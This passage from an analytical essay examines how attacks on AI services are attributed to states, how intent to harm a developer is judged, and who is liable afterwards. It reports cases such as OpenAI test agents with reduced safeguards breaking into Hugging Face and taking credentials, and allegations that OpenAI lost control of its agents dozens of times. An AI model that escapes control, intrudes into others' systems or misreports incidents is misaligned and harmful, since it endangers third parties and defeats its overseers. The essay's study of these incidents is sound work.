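| The disclosure mentioned no ransom demand | Likely | Plausible, as a demand might come later | Likely |

An observer could justifiably have said that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face and taken credentials, and that nobody had publicly identified its operator. *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), from Axios the news outlet, not the package, reported roughly this and noted that the model was also unknown. The observer could reasonably have suspected either spies or criminals, since both commit many intrusions, but nothing public justified naming a country.

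The best clue was the research tool, which correctly suggested a runaway test. But attackers use such tools too, so it could only have made that explanation slightly more likely.

Even the victim's guesses were wrong. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that his team had probably caught the attack before "the initiating humans" got involved, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). The people involved had started a test, not an attack on Hugging Face. The company's disclosure suggested that the model was either a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one, which anyone could download. It didn't consider the true explanation, that a developer was testing its own model with the safeguards reduced, so an observer who divided all their probability between the two suggested explanations would have assigned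 it no probability.

Many reports that week used the word "Chinese", but only because Hugging Face had analysed the attack with a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, after American models refused to help. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had broken in. He is probably right, although an accident during testing would have been just as possible at a Chinese company. If the attacking model had been a Chinese open-weight one, investigators could have learned almost nothing from its origin about who was running it.

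Hugging Face's records could also have misled an investigator. Anyone who found the name of OpenAI's server in them might have concluded that a hacker had broken into OpenAI and was attacking from there. The agents had broken into Modal's customer and attacked from its systems in the same way.

### Anonymous Sudan, DeepSeek and the Claude espionage campaign

In November 2023, a group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility for repeatedly knocking ChatGPT offline with a flood of traffic, which is a denial-of-service attack rather than a compromise. Many researchers already suspected that the group was a Russian front because it had allied itself with the pro-Russian hacking group KillNet, sometimes posted in Russian, and seemed to have more money for servers than volunteers would.

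In October 2024, the United States unsealed charges against two Sudanese brothers, Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer, 22, and Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer, 27 (The Record, *Sudanese brothers charged for ‘Anonymous Sudan’ attacks targeting critical infrastructure*). *Two Sudanese nationals indicted for operating the Anonymous Sudan group* (Paganini, 2024) lists ChatGPT among the victims. The FBI regarded the attacks on famous targets as advertisements for a service that Anonymous Sudan sold (Krebs on Security, 2024).

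A business like that would also explain the money, and perhaps the useful Russian connections. The charges weaken the argument that only a state-backed group could have carried out the attacks, though they don't rule out help from Russian officials. The American case also had evidence that the earlier researchers lacked. According to the official announcement, reproduced in Flashpoint's *Two Sudanese Nationals Indicted for Alleged Role in Anonymous Sudan Cyberattacks* (2024), the government had seized the group's attack tool under court warrants seven months earlier.

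The evidence in DeepSeek's case is much weaker. On 27 January 2025, the company announced that it was limiting new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks", but it didn't name an attacker. Chinese state media then reported that a Chinese security company had traced attacking addresses to the United States, which supports little more than the claim that some of the machines were there. DeepSeek's sudden popularity may also have caused some of its trouble, and outsiders would need its traffic records to judge how much.

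In November 2025, Anthropic attributed the espionage campaign run with Claude to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’* (Smith, 2025) reported that Anthropic made this attribution with "high confidence". The company's full account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), describes how the group, which it labels GTG-1002, used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and breached a handful of them, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic thought the group was Chinese.

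In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons for attributing the campaign to China. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and China's Ministry of State Security would want access to the targets. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he couldn't reveal all the evidence.

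The overlap with earlier groups could be strong evidence, but Klein gave no details that would let anyone judge it. The office hours are weaker evidence. Several countries share China's time zone, and although the holiday narrows the list, an attacker faking the pattern could take it off too. Working hours are also becoming less useful as attackers automate their work. In the Claude campaign, people still had to approve important steps, so the logs showed when they were working, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face kept going through a weekend.

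Critics objected mainly to the lack of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as server addresses and fingerprints of malicious files. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explained that other organisations use these traces to check whether the same attackers have reached them. The Stack quoted a security consultant who complained that Anthropic hadn't offered even an "attribution hint". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories. Sharing them privately may help defenders, but the public can't tell whether the recipients agree with the attribution to China.

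Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a different objection in the same CyberScoop article. She found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could use their own, and guessed that they wanted to be seen. They may instead have found Claude better and expected to get away with it. Her observation could also count slightly against the attribution.

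Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that a Chinese embassy spokesperson called Anthropic's attribution of GTG-1002 to China "unfounded speculation", and noted that no independent agency had confirmed the attribution. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods and groups, lists GTG-1002 as having a "likely China nexus". That wording is more cautious than Anthropic's, and the entry isn't independent confirmation if it relies on Anthropic's report.

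Anthropic's attribution is plausible, and the company saw closely what the operators did. But the attribution is much harder to check than Google's attribution of the Axios attack. Google published the server addresses and file fingerprints from the attack along with its reasons, so a sceptic could look for a mistake.

### What a credible attribution should contain

Anyone making a credible attribution should specify whether they blame a machine, a group or a government, and how involved the government was. They should state their confidence in each claim separately. For example, Google could reasonably be more confident that the Axios attackers belonged to UNC1069 than that an official in Pyongyang had approved the attack.

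Investigators who attribute an intrusion to a state should list the main clues, including any that don't fit the conclusion, and explain how a forger could have produced them. If their case depends on an earlier attribution, they should say so, because any mistake in it would carry over. They should also include indicators that others can check, the explanations they rejected, and any interest they have in the conclusion.

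Publishing evidence can destroy its source, which is the usual argument for withholding it. An attacker who learns that a server exposed the operation will stop using it, and an informant may go to prison or die. This is a good reason to withhold intercepted messages and anything that could identify a person, but a weaker reason to withhold traces that the attackers already know about. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts, so the operators knew that it had found them, though they may not have known which habits exposed them. Anthropic could have listed the server addresses without revealing how it had recognised the group.

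Secrecy can also be partial or temporary. A developer can show the evidence to a government agency or an outside investigator and let them publish their own conclusion, even if they disagree with the developer. Governments sometimes release details later, as the United States did in the Olympic Destroyer case.

Until somebody else has checked the evidence, the developer can publish the findings it can support. The pharmacy chatbot's developer might announce that an intruder used a stolen password to change the prompt, that it has moderate confidence that the malware resembles a named group's, and that it doesn't know whether any government was involved.

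## Whether the aim was to harm the developer

Suppose the pharmacy's investigators get further than most and show that the intruder who rewrote the chatbot's prompt works for a foreign intelligence service. They still don't know whether the service's officers meant to embarrass the developer or damaged the prompt by accident while looking for the pharmacy's customer records, and the developer loses the same customers in either case.

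A developer that accuses a state of trying to ruin it is relying on four premises:

1. The state gains if the developer becomes weaker.
2. The state can cause visible harm through the developer's product.
3. Causing that harm serves the state better than anything else it could do with the same access.
4. The state accepts the risk that somebody will expose it.

### What a state gains from a weaker developer

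China has the most obvious reason to want American AI developers weaker. In October 2025, the Communist Party made AI a strategic priority in its recommendations for the next five-year plan. But a scandal at one developer may not help Beijing much. Customers who leave OpenAI can go to Anthropic or Google, so China gains only if people distrust American AI in general. Chinese companies and hackers also benefit from American AI products as they are. If Anthropic's accusations are right, Chinese laboratories have trained their models on Claude's answers, and state hackers have used Claude as a tool.

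A single change to Grok's prompt embarrassed xAI, so a state could certainly cause visible harm through a product. The harm may not last, since Grok kept operating, as ChatGPT did after its sycophantic update. An attacker who wanted lasting damage would probably need to injure people or repeat the attack, and repeating it would leave more evidence for investigators.

### Scandal or spying

The third premise is the weakest. An intruder inside an AI developer can read what millions of people and companies type, copy the model's weights, or plant a backdoor in a coding assistant. Each of these is worth more if the developer doesn't know about it. A scandal makes the developer search its systems, and it may then find the intruder and replace every stolen credential. Banerjee and Aarne add that even rich states have only a few zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't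 know about) and may not want to waste them on lesser targets.

The choice can be written as a comparison. Let G be what the state gains from the scandal, s the value of one month of secret access, n the number of months the access would otherwise last, p the added chance that somebody blames the state, and R the cost of being blamed. The scandal is worth causing only if

G > s × n + p × R.

If G is 50, s is 10, p is 0.2 and R is 100 (all invented values), an intruder who expects another year of access would lose 120 in spying and an expected 20 in retaliation, for a gain of 50. With only two months of access left, the total expected loss falls to 40, and causing a scandal becomes worthwhile.

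The objection is therefore strong when the intruder's access is secure, but weak when the intruder is about to lose it. An intruder can also steal first and cause a scandal afterwards, and one agency may want publicity even if another would rather keep the access secret.

An attack could harm the developer quickly, even though lawsuits take years. Injured customers, journalists and regulators would start asking questions within days, without any prompting from abroad, and the developer would have to answer them while it was still working out what had happened. The attack could therefore serve a government that wants results before a particular summit or product launch, even if nobody won a case.

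The other objection is that propaganda is cheaper, since a government can pay people to say that a chatbot is dangerous without breaking into anything. But cheap propaganda often fails. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) notes that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether these campaigns change public opinion. Real victims of a real failure would be much more convincing than fake accounts, and that is the best reason a state could have for spending more to compromise the chatbot.

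Banerjee and Aarne expect the risk of diplomatic costs and retaliation if exposed to restrain states that attack American companies. But a product scandal offers unusually good cover, because people already expect chatbots to misbehave. People would suspect the developer first, and if it then blamed a foreign government, many would take that for an excuse.

The more closely an attack resembles an ordinary failure, the less evidence there will be that anyone intended it, which makes an accusation harder to support.

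### Sony Pictures, 2014

The clearest precedent for a state punishing a company through a break-in is the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures. The studio was preparing to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. *North Korea and the Sony Hack* (Haggard and Lindsay, 2015) recounts that in July the North Korean government asked the US government to block the film and protested to the UN Secretary-General.

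Sony executives received a demand for money that had no apparent link to North Korea. Some days later, on 24 November, a neon skeleton appeared on the studio's computer screens with the name "Guardians of Peace". The malware behind it made thousands of computers unusable, and Sony took its whole network offline, according to *Update in Sony Investigation*, an FBI statement from the Justice Department.

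The hackers then published what they had stolen, including several films, executives' emails, contracts and employees' health records. They released it in batches, which kept the story in the news for weeks. Reporters searched the emails for scandalous material, so the hackers didn't have to write any.

The group first mentioned the film on 8 December, two weeks after the skeleton appeared, when it demanded that Sony halt the release. Huddleston (2014) reported in *Self-described Sony hackers want studio to stop showing ‘The Interview’* that more corporate documents were leaked with the demand. On 16 December the group threatened cinemas that planned to show the film and told people to remember 11 September 2001. The FBI knew of no credible plot, but the major chains refused to show the film. Condon (2014) described in *NYC premiere of Rogen film canceled as threats fly* how the damage spread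 from Sony to the cinemas and their customers. Sony suspended the release on 17 December, and the hackers stopped the next day.

On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government and said it had intended to inflict "significant harm on a U.S. business" and to suppress free speech. Many security experts doubted this at the time, with some suspecting a false flag and others disgruntled employees. The evidence became much more detailed in September 2018, when prosecutors unsealed a complaint against a programmer called Park Jin Hyok. The complaint ran to 172 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department announces charges against North Korean in 2014 Sony hack* (2018). In 2021 prosecutors added two more defendants and alleged that all three men belonged to North Korea's military intelligence agency, but none of them has stood trial.

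Prosecutors describe the attack on Sony Pictures as retaliation for *The Interview*, and the choice of victims supports this. The Justice Department's *3 North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyber-attacks* alleges that the group also targeted AMC Theatres, which was going to show the film, and broke into Mammoth Screen, which was producing a drama about a British nuclear scientist held prisoner in North Korea. A thief looking for money would have little reason to choose these three companies together.

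Prosecutors also accuse the same hackers of stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. A group's usual motive is therefore a poor guide to its aim in a particular attack. UNC1069 usually attacks for money, but that doesn't by itself prove that it attacked Axios for money.

North Korea most likely harmed Sony both to punish it and to pressure it into stopping *The Interview*. If stopping the film was the only aim, it is odd that the threats and leaks didn't resume when Sony soon changed its mind and released it in cinemas and online. Haggard and Lindsay suggest that the hackers may have finished what they intended, or that President Obama's promise to respond frightened them. But a group that wanted only revenge had no need to make a demand.

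Haggard and Lindsay judge that Sony suffered only minor financial losses and that the hack gave a badly reviewed film enormous free advertising. That may understate the damage to the people in charge. The studio's co-chairman, Amy Pascal, whose leaked emails had embarrassed her, lost her post in February 2015. Sony faced its first lawsuits on 15 December 2014, while the attack was still going on, and agreed in October 2015 to pay up to $8 million to settle claims over the leaked data.

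North Korea faced few consequences for this. In January 2015 the United States imposed sanctions on three organisations and ten officials, which Haggard and Lindsay call largely symbolic because so many sanctions were already in place.

### Where the comparison with an AI service fails

The Sony hackers wanted people to know about their attack, because they could hardly demand that a film be withdrawn without announcing themselves. A state that discredits a chatbot by changing its answers needs to hide the break-in, because the public has to believe that the developer built a bad product, and some of the blame shifts to the intruder once the break-in is known.

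The value of the access differs too. Sony had films, contracts and gossip, so North Korea gave up little intelligence by revealing itself. Access to a leading AI developer could supply a spy agency with intelligence for years. In the comparison above, s was small for Sony and would be large for OpenAI.

Sony had also insulted a particular head of state in a film. Investigators therefore had a grievance that the suspect had put in writing months earlier, and they could compare the timing of the attack with the film's release date. Rivalry over AI provides neither kind of evidence. A government may be angry that a developer banned its hackers and published a report on them, but several governments could have that complaint at once.

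North Korea was also unusually hard to punish. Haggard and Lindsay point out that it had only 1,024 internet addresses and little exposure to retaliatory attacks. China, by contrast, sells goods to the countries whose companies it would be attacking, and its own AI companies could lose foreign customers.

The comparison works best for an attack that doesn't touch the model. Someone who stole the conversations of a few million users from an AI developer and published them in batches would be doing what the Guardians of Peace did, but with more embarrassing material and many more victims.

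### Signs of intent

Five kinds of evidence could help distinguish intended harm from a side effect. None is conclusive, and each has an innocent explanation that an investigator should test first.

An attacker who wants a scandal will choose offensive content. If a pharmacy's chatbot starts insulting patients of one religion, newspapers will quickly report it. A spy or thief would want the chatbot to behave normally. Chatbots also offend people without being tampered with, so the content is most useful as evidence of intent when investigators have already found an unauthorised change and can read the added text. An instruction to insult patients is much harder to explain as a careless mistake than a misplaced paragraph about ibuprofen.

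An incident's closeness to an important event is easy to overrate as evidence of intent. Suppose a developer has one such event every thirty days, such as a product launch, a court hearing or a vote on AI exports. An incident on a random day has a 7 in 30 chance, or 23 per cent, of falling within three days of one. Investigators may learn more from when the incident happened in the course of the intrusion. If the intruder had been quiet for months and caused the incident just after the developer began changing passwords, they may have been using their access before they lost it.

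Coordinated publicity is strong evidence of an aim to harm the developer only if it shows foreknowledge, because state media and fake accounts will seize on any scandal at an American company, including an accident. A network of fake accounts would show foreknowledge if it described the chatbot's insults an hour before the first patient received one.

Invented complainants falsely claim that the product injured them. A developer can often detect them by checking their stories against its records, since a person who never had an account can't have received the answer shown in their screenshot. But invented complainants may also claim to have been hurt in a real accident, and the people who invented them may not be the people who broke into the service.

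The last sign of an aim to harm the developer is an absence of theft or spying. If the intruder could have copied valuable data for months and the logs show that they only edited a prompt, spying becomes less likely. This inference depends on good logs, because copying leaves fewer traces than editing. What happened to any stolen data also matters. The Sony hackers took a great deal of data and then published it, which is closer to an attack on the company's reputation than to espionage.

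An attacker could avoid leaving most of these signs. Real customers and regulators would act without prompting, so a state does not need to invent complainants or arrange publicity. The absence of such signs is therefore only weak evidence that the state did not aim to harm the developer.

### The fake victims of a ChatGPT leak

At least one network of fake accounts has tried to damage an AI developer's reputation by inventing victims. Starting in late 2025, accounts on X claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls the claims entirely false and links the accounts to China.

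OpenAI found the link through a group of ChatGPT users it had banned. They wrote in Simplified Chinese, used terms common in China's public security system and asked for cartoons attacking American tariffs. One of them described the accounts they ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood websites with coordinated comments. Fake accounts on X posted the group's material, and the supposed victims of the leak reposted some of it. Once, accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

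This is reasonable evidence that the two sets of accounts worked together. The evidence linking them to the Chinese state is weaker. OpenAI couldn't establish which institution the ChatGPT users belonged to, and it describes their connection to the fake victims only as likely. A business that rents out fake accounts would leave similar traces, since it might post for several customers in one afternoon. On Healey's scale, the public evidence might support "tolerated", but it doesn't show that an official ordered the activity.

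The aim is easier to infer, because people who pretend that ChatGPT ruined their lives presumably want others to distrust it. OpenAI also points to the timing, soon after the Communist Party made AI a priority and during a sharp dispute over tariffs. But China and the United States have been in some kind of dispute in most recent months.

OpenAI compares the campaign to one from 2022, in which a Chinese network known as Dragonbridge attacked three rare-earth mining companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Influence Op Tries to Undermine Western Rare Earth Firms*, the security company Mandiant found fake accounts posing as Texans who feared that a planned processing plant would harm their health and environment. The Insurance Journal's *China Digital Campaign Used Social Media to Target Mining Firms* (2022) reported that researchers considered it rare for such a campaign to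 single out one industry. Two of the three companies learned of the 2022 campaign only from Mandiant.

The ChatGPT campaign had almost no effect either. Most posts got little or no response, and OpenAI found no sign that the story spread beyond X or that any real account with a large following repeated it.

In the same report, OpenAI described a second campaign, in which accounts posing as Americans complained that AI data centres were raising electricity bills. OpenAI traced it to what was probably a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The campaign targeted the industry as a whole. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) pointed out that the posts used true facts, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that others in the technology industry had been making similar accusations. A company that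 wants to build data centres benefits if people associate opposition to them with Beijing. That is a reason to check OpenAI's evidence but not to dismiss it, especially since OpenAI itself reported that the campaign had failed.

*OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI banned two groups that had created more elaborate fakes. An Iranian group had invented seven Western journalists and published nearly 100 articles in their names. A Russian group spreading propaganda against Ukraine was behind a fake Latin American think tank, and some of its helpers didn't know whom they were working for. Neither operation targeted an AI company, but a fake expert on AI safety would be no harder to invent than a fake war correspondent.

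### Whether any case establishes all four claims

As of December 2026, no public case establishes that a state compromised an AI service, caused harm by doing so, and aimed to hurt the developer. The table compares the nearest cases with the attack on Sony.

| Case | Compromise | Harm from the compromise | State link | Aim to hurt the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios package, at OpenAI | Yes | Replacement of certificates; no known harm to users | Good evidence of a North Korea-linked group | No evidence; OpenAI was one of many victims |
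| Grok's prompt | Yes, if xAI's account is right | Offensive replies and embarrassment | None alleged | Unknown |
| Claude espionage campaign | No, misuse | None from a compromise | China, on evidence that is mostly private | No evidence; the operators were spying |
| Fake ChatGPT victims | No | None | Likely Chinese; institution unknown | Likely |
| Sony Pictures | Yes | Wiped computers, leaks, a suspended film | North Korea, according to the FBI and prosecutors | Yes, according to the FBI and prosecutors |

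There is no evidence that the confirmed break-ins were meant to harm an AI developer, and the best evidence of such an aim comes from a case in which nobody broke in. A state could still have carried out such an attack undetected, since a successful one would look like an ordinary failure. But a developer that accuses a state of this has no earlier example from its own industry to make the accusation more believable.

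### A hypothetical accusation in numbers

The case and the probabilities below are invented. The pharmacy's chatbot has been insulting patients, the developer's change log shows an edit that nobody approved, and the malware resembles a state-linked group's. An investigator estimates:

| Claim | Probability, if the claims above it are true | Probability that all claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|
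| A compromise happened | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| It caused the harm | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| A state was behind it | 0.7 | 0.504 |
| The aim was to hurt the developer | 0.2 | 0.1008 |

The full accusation has a probability of about 10 per cent, although three of its four parts are individually likely. The developer could fairly announce that an intruder probably caused the insults, since the probability of that is 72 per cent. The claim that a state was also to blame is only slightly more likely than not, and the further claim that the state meant to ruin the company is probably false.

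Better evidence of motive can help only up to a point. Suppose the investigator discovers that fake accounts linked to the same state described the insults before they began, and judges this six times as likely if the aim was to hurt the developer. The odds on that aim rise from 1 to 4 to 6 to 4, a probability of 0.6, and the full accusation rises to

0.504 × 0.6 ≈ 0.30.

Even a signed confession of motive couldn't raise the overall probability above 0.504 unless it also strengthened the earlier claims. Evidence of foreknowledge probably would strengthen them, because accounts that predict an incident also make it more likely that somebody planned it and that the state was involved. The investigator should then revise all four estimates.

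## Liability, reputation and insurance after an attack

Suppose investigators prove that a foreign intelligence service rewrote the pharmacy chatbot's prompt, and that the chatbot's bad advice put the woman who asked about painkillers in hospital. She has medical bills and lost wages. The intelligence officers are most to blame for her injury, but she will almost certainly sue the pharmacy and the developer instead.

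### Why the developer gets sued

In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 blocks most lawsuits against foreign governments. It has an exception for injuries that a government wrongfully causes on American soil, but courts have required the whole wrongful act to take place there. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against a man who accused Ethiopia of infecting his home computer in Maryland with spyware, because the planning had happened abroad. Another exception, for terrorism, applies only to states on an official American list and to acts such as killing and torture. North Korea is on the list, but China and Russia aren't.

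Individual hackers are rarely worth suing. They usually stay in countries that won't extradite them, and a court can't easily seize their money. After the 2014 break-in at Yahoo, American prosecutors charged two Russian intelligence officers and two hackers. Only one of the four, a hacker who lived in Canada, went to an American prison.

The developer has revenue, insurance and a known address. The woman may sue the pharmacy first, since she was its customer, and the pharmacy may then demand the money from the developer under their contract. Many software contracts cap what the supplier must pay, but the cap binds only the parties, so it wouldn't stop the woman from suing the developer directly.

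American courts are still working out what form such a claim should take. Rinkerman, in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, identifies two disputes in recent chatbot cases: whether a chatbot's answers are a product that can be defective or speech that the law protects, and whether a provider has a duty to identify likely misuse. The cases he discusses involve chatbots that allegedly helped people harm themselves or others, and none involves an intruder.

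### When somebody else's crime is an excuse

To win a negligence case, the woman must show that the developer owed her reasonable care, that it didn't take that care, and that this caused her injury. A famous American test, from a 1947 case about a drifting barge, compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) and the size of that harm (L). Skipping the precaution is negligent if

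B < P × L.

Suppose that requiring a second person to approve every prompt change would cost a developer $200,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $50 million disaster by one percentage point. The requirement would save an expected $500,000 a year, so a developer that didn't adopt it would have been negligent.

The developer will argue that a spy caused the injury. In law, a later act that relieves the defendant of responsibility is called a superseding cause. A deliberate crime often counts as one, but not if it is the very danger the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock can't escape blame for a burglary just because the burglar chose to commit it.

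Two American bombing cases show that liability for an attack can depend on whether the defendant should have foreseen it. In 1998 a federal appeals court refused to hold makers of ammonium nitrate fertiliser liable for the Oklahoma City bombing. They had sold an ordinary product, and the court thought they couldn't have been expected to foresee the bombers' crime. In 2005, by contrast, a jury assigned the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey 68 per cent of the blame for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, and the terrorists 32 per cent. The Port Authority had kept the site's public car park open even though its own security planners had warned in 1985 that somebody could put a bomb there. New York's highest court overturned the result in 2011, but only because the Port Authority was acting as a government body when it decided how to protect the site, a defence that a private developer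 couldn't use.

The fertiliser case resembles misuse of an AI service, where a criminal uses a working product as a tool. The car park case resembles a compromise, because the attacker got into something the defendant controlled and had received warnings about. A developer would therefore find it hard to call a state attack unforeseeable, especially if it had publicly warned of such attacks for years.

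The attacker's identity matters more to causation. The woman must show that reasonable care would probably have prevented her injury. For example, a second approval might have stopped nine in ten criminals but only four in ten intelligence services. It would then probably have prevented a criminal's edit but not an intelligence service's, so in the second case the developer could win even though it was careless. This is the best version of the state-attacker defence, but it needs evidence about how the intruders got in. It fails if they used a stolen password on an account without two-factor login, because an amateur could have done the same.

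### Four breaches blamed on states

Four large thefts of personal data give some idea of how much a state attacker helps in practice.

| Company | Whom American authorities blamed | Affected | Main settlements and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo (2014) | Two Russian intelligence officers and two hackers | 500 million accounts | $117.5 million to users, covering several breaches; $80 million to shareholders; $35 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
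| Anthem, a health insurer (2014–15) | A China-based group, according to prosecutors; insurance regulators thought with medium confidence that a foreign government was behind it | 78.8 million people | $115 million to customers; $16 million to the federal health department; $48.2 million to states |
| Equifax, a credit bureau (2017) | Four members of China's military | 147 million people | $575 million to $700 million to consumers, states and federal agencies; $149 million to shareholders |
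| Marriott (2014–18) | China, according to senior officials; prosecutors charged nobody | Up to 383 million guest records | £18.4 million to Britain's data regulator; $52 million to American states |

All four companies paid, and in three of the cases officials or regulators had blamed a foreign government, or said one was probably responsible, before the main American settlements. The exception is Equifax, which settled in July 2019, about seven months before prosecutors charged the Chinese officers. In January 2019, a judge had let negligence claims against Equifax go ahead, partly because the company had received repeated warnings about its security. It had left a flaw unrepaired for months after a fix came out.

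However, these settlements left undecided whether a foreign government's involvement excuses a careless company, and companies sometimes settle weak claims to avoid the expense of a trial. The sums are also small per person. Even the full $700 million comes to less than $5 for each person in the Equifax breach. A chatbot that put people in hospital would hurt far fewer people, but each would have a much larger claim.

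The Anthem case offers some support for the defence. The insurance regulators who suspected a foreign government also concluded that Anthem had taken reasonable precautions before the breach, and they didn't fine it. Marriott benefited instead from the terms of its loyalty programme, in which guests had waived the right to a class action. A federal appeals court blocked one on that ground in 2025.

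Defendants have also used state involvement to argue that a breach harmed no one. After Chinese hackers took the records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, a trial judge dismissed the victims' lawsuits. The argument was that spies collect such records for espionage, so the victims had little reason to fear identity fraud. An appeals court revived the claims in 2019 because a hacker can want to commit both espionage and fraud, and the government agreed in 2022 to pay $63 million. The argument would not work against someone whose injuries had already required hospital treatment.

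### SolarWinds and Microsoft

Companies can also be sued over what they said about their security. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in an update to Orion, network software made by SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. In October 2023 the SEC, the American securities regulator, sued SolarWinds and its head of security. It accused them of misleading investors by praising the company's security in public while employees described serious weaknesses in private.

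Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds in July 2024. He rejected the SEC's theory that a law about accounting controls also covers cybersecurity, and found that the company had adequately warned investors that hackers might break in. He let one main claim continue, about a statement on the company's website that described good password and access controls. The SEC dropped that claim in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. SolarWinds had already agreed to pay shareholders $26 million in a separate lawsuit.

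In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to China read email at 22 organisations that used Microsoft's cloud service, including the accounts of the American commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge login credentials. A 2024 report by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private experts, judged that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage in 2021 and hadn't automated the job, while other large cloud companies had better protections. When the report came out, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

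The board couldn't fine Microsoft or order it to compensate anyone. But its comparison of Microsoft with rivals is the kind of evidence a negligence lawyer looks for, because it shows that ordinary precautions existed. The report also shows that a developer's best defence, that the attacker was a highly capable state, can fail. Such a state carried out this intrusion, and investigators working for the victim's own government still put much of the blame on the supplier.

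### The new European rules

A European plaintiff may not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which was adopted in 2024 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive requires a person injured by a defective product to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on the manufacturer's own servers. It exempts free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts must take safety-related cybersecurity requirements into account. A security weakness that lets an intruder easily rewrite a chatbot could therefore make the chatbot defective.

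If a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the manufacturer is still liable to the victim for all of it. The directive's introduction gives the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw. The manufacturer can try to recover the money from the hacker, but is unlikely to succeed if the hacker was working for a foreign government.

Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, updates or missing security updates within the manufacturer's control. The developer of a hosted chatbot keeps that control for as long as the service runs. The developer and the pharmacy could both be liable, because a model can be a component of a larger product.

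The developer has a better chance of avoiding liability if the intruder poisoned the training data. Unless a member state opts out, a manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Since Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects some kinds of poisoning, a developer could argue that even a perfect search would have found nothing. It would have to prove this, and a court can order it to disclose evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

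It is less clear whether bad advice counts as a product defect. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes pure information. Nobody knows yet whether courts will treat a chatbot like the newspaper, as developers will argue, or accept injured people's argument that software which generates personal medical answers is malfunctioning when those answers are wrong.

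The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or a breach of privacy by itself, so a European Yahoo user would have to claim under another law.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. This appears to be the first lawsuit by an American state over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). OpenAI can't blame an outside attacker, because its own models did the hacking.

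The suit mainly claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it unreasonably endangers the public, and that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about safety. YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026) gives the fullest account of the complaint. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warnings for six weeks, and it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but publicly reported 27 such incidents. OpenAI allegedly responded to a state subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents.

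These are allegations, and the gap between 80 and 27 may partly reflect different ideas of what counts as losing control. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the spokesman also pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the incident. Similar problems at other companies could help OpenAI show that it met the industry's normal standard, but they could also help the state show that OpenAI knew about the danger.

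California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from them, and impose up to $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The total depends on how the court counts. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

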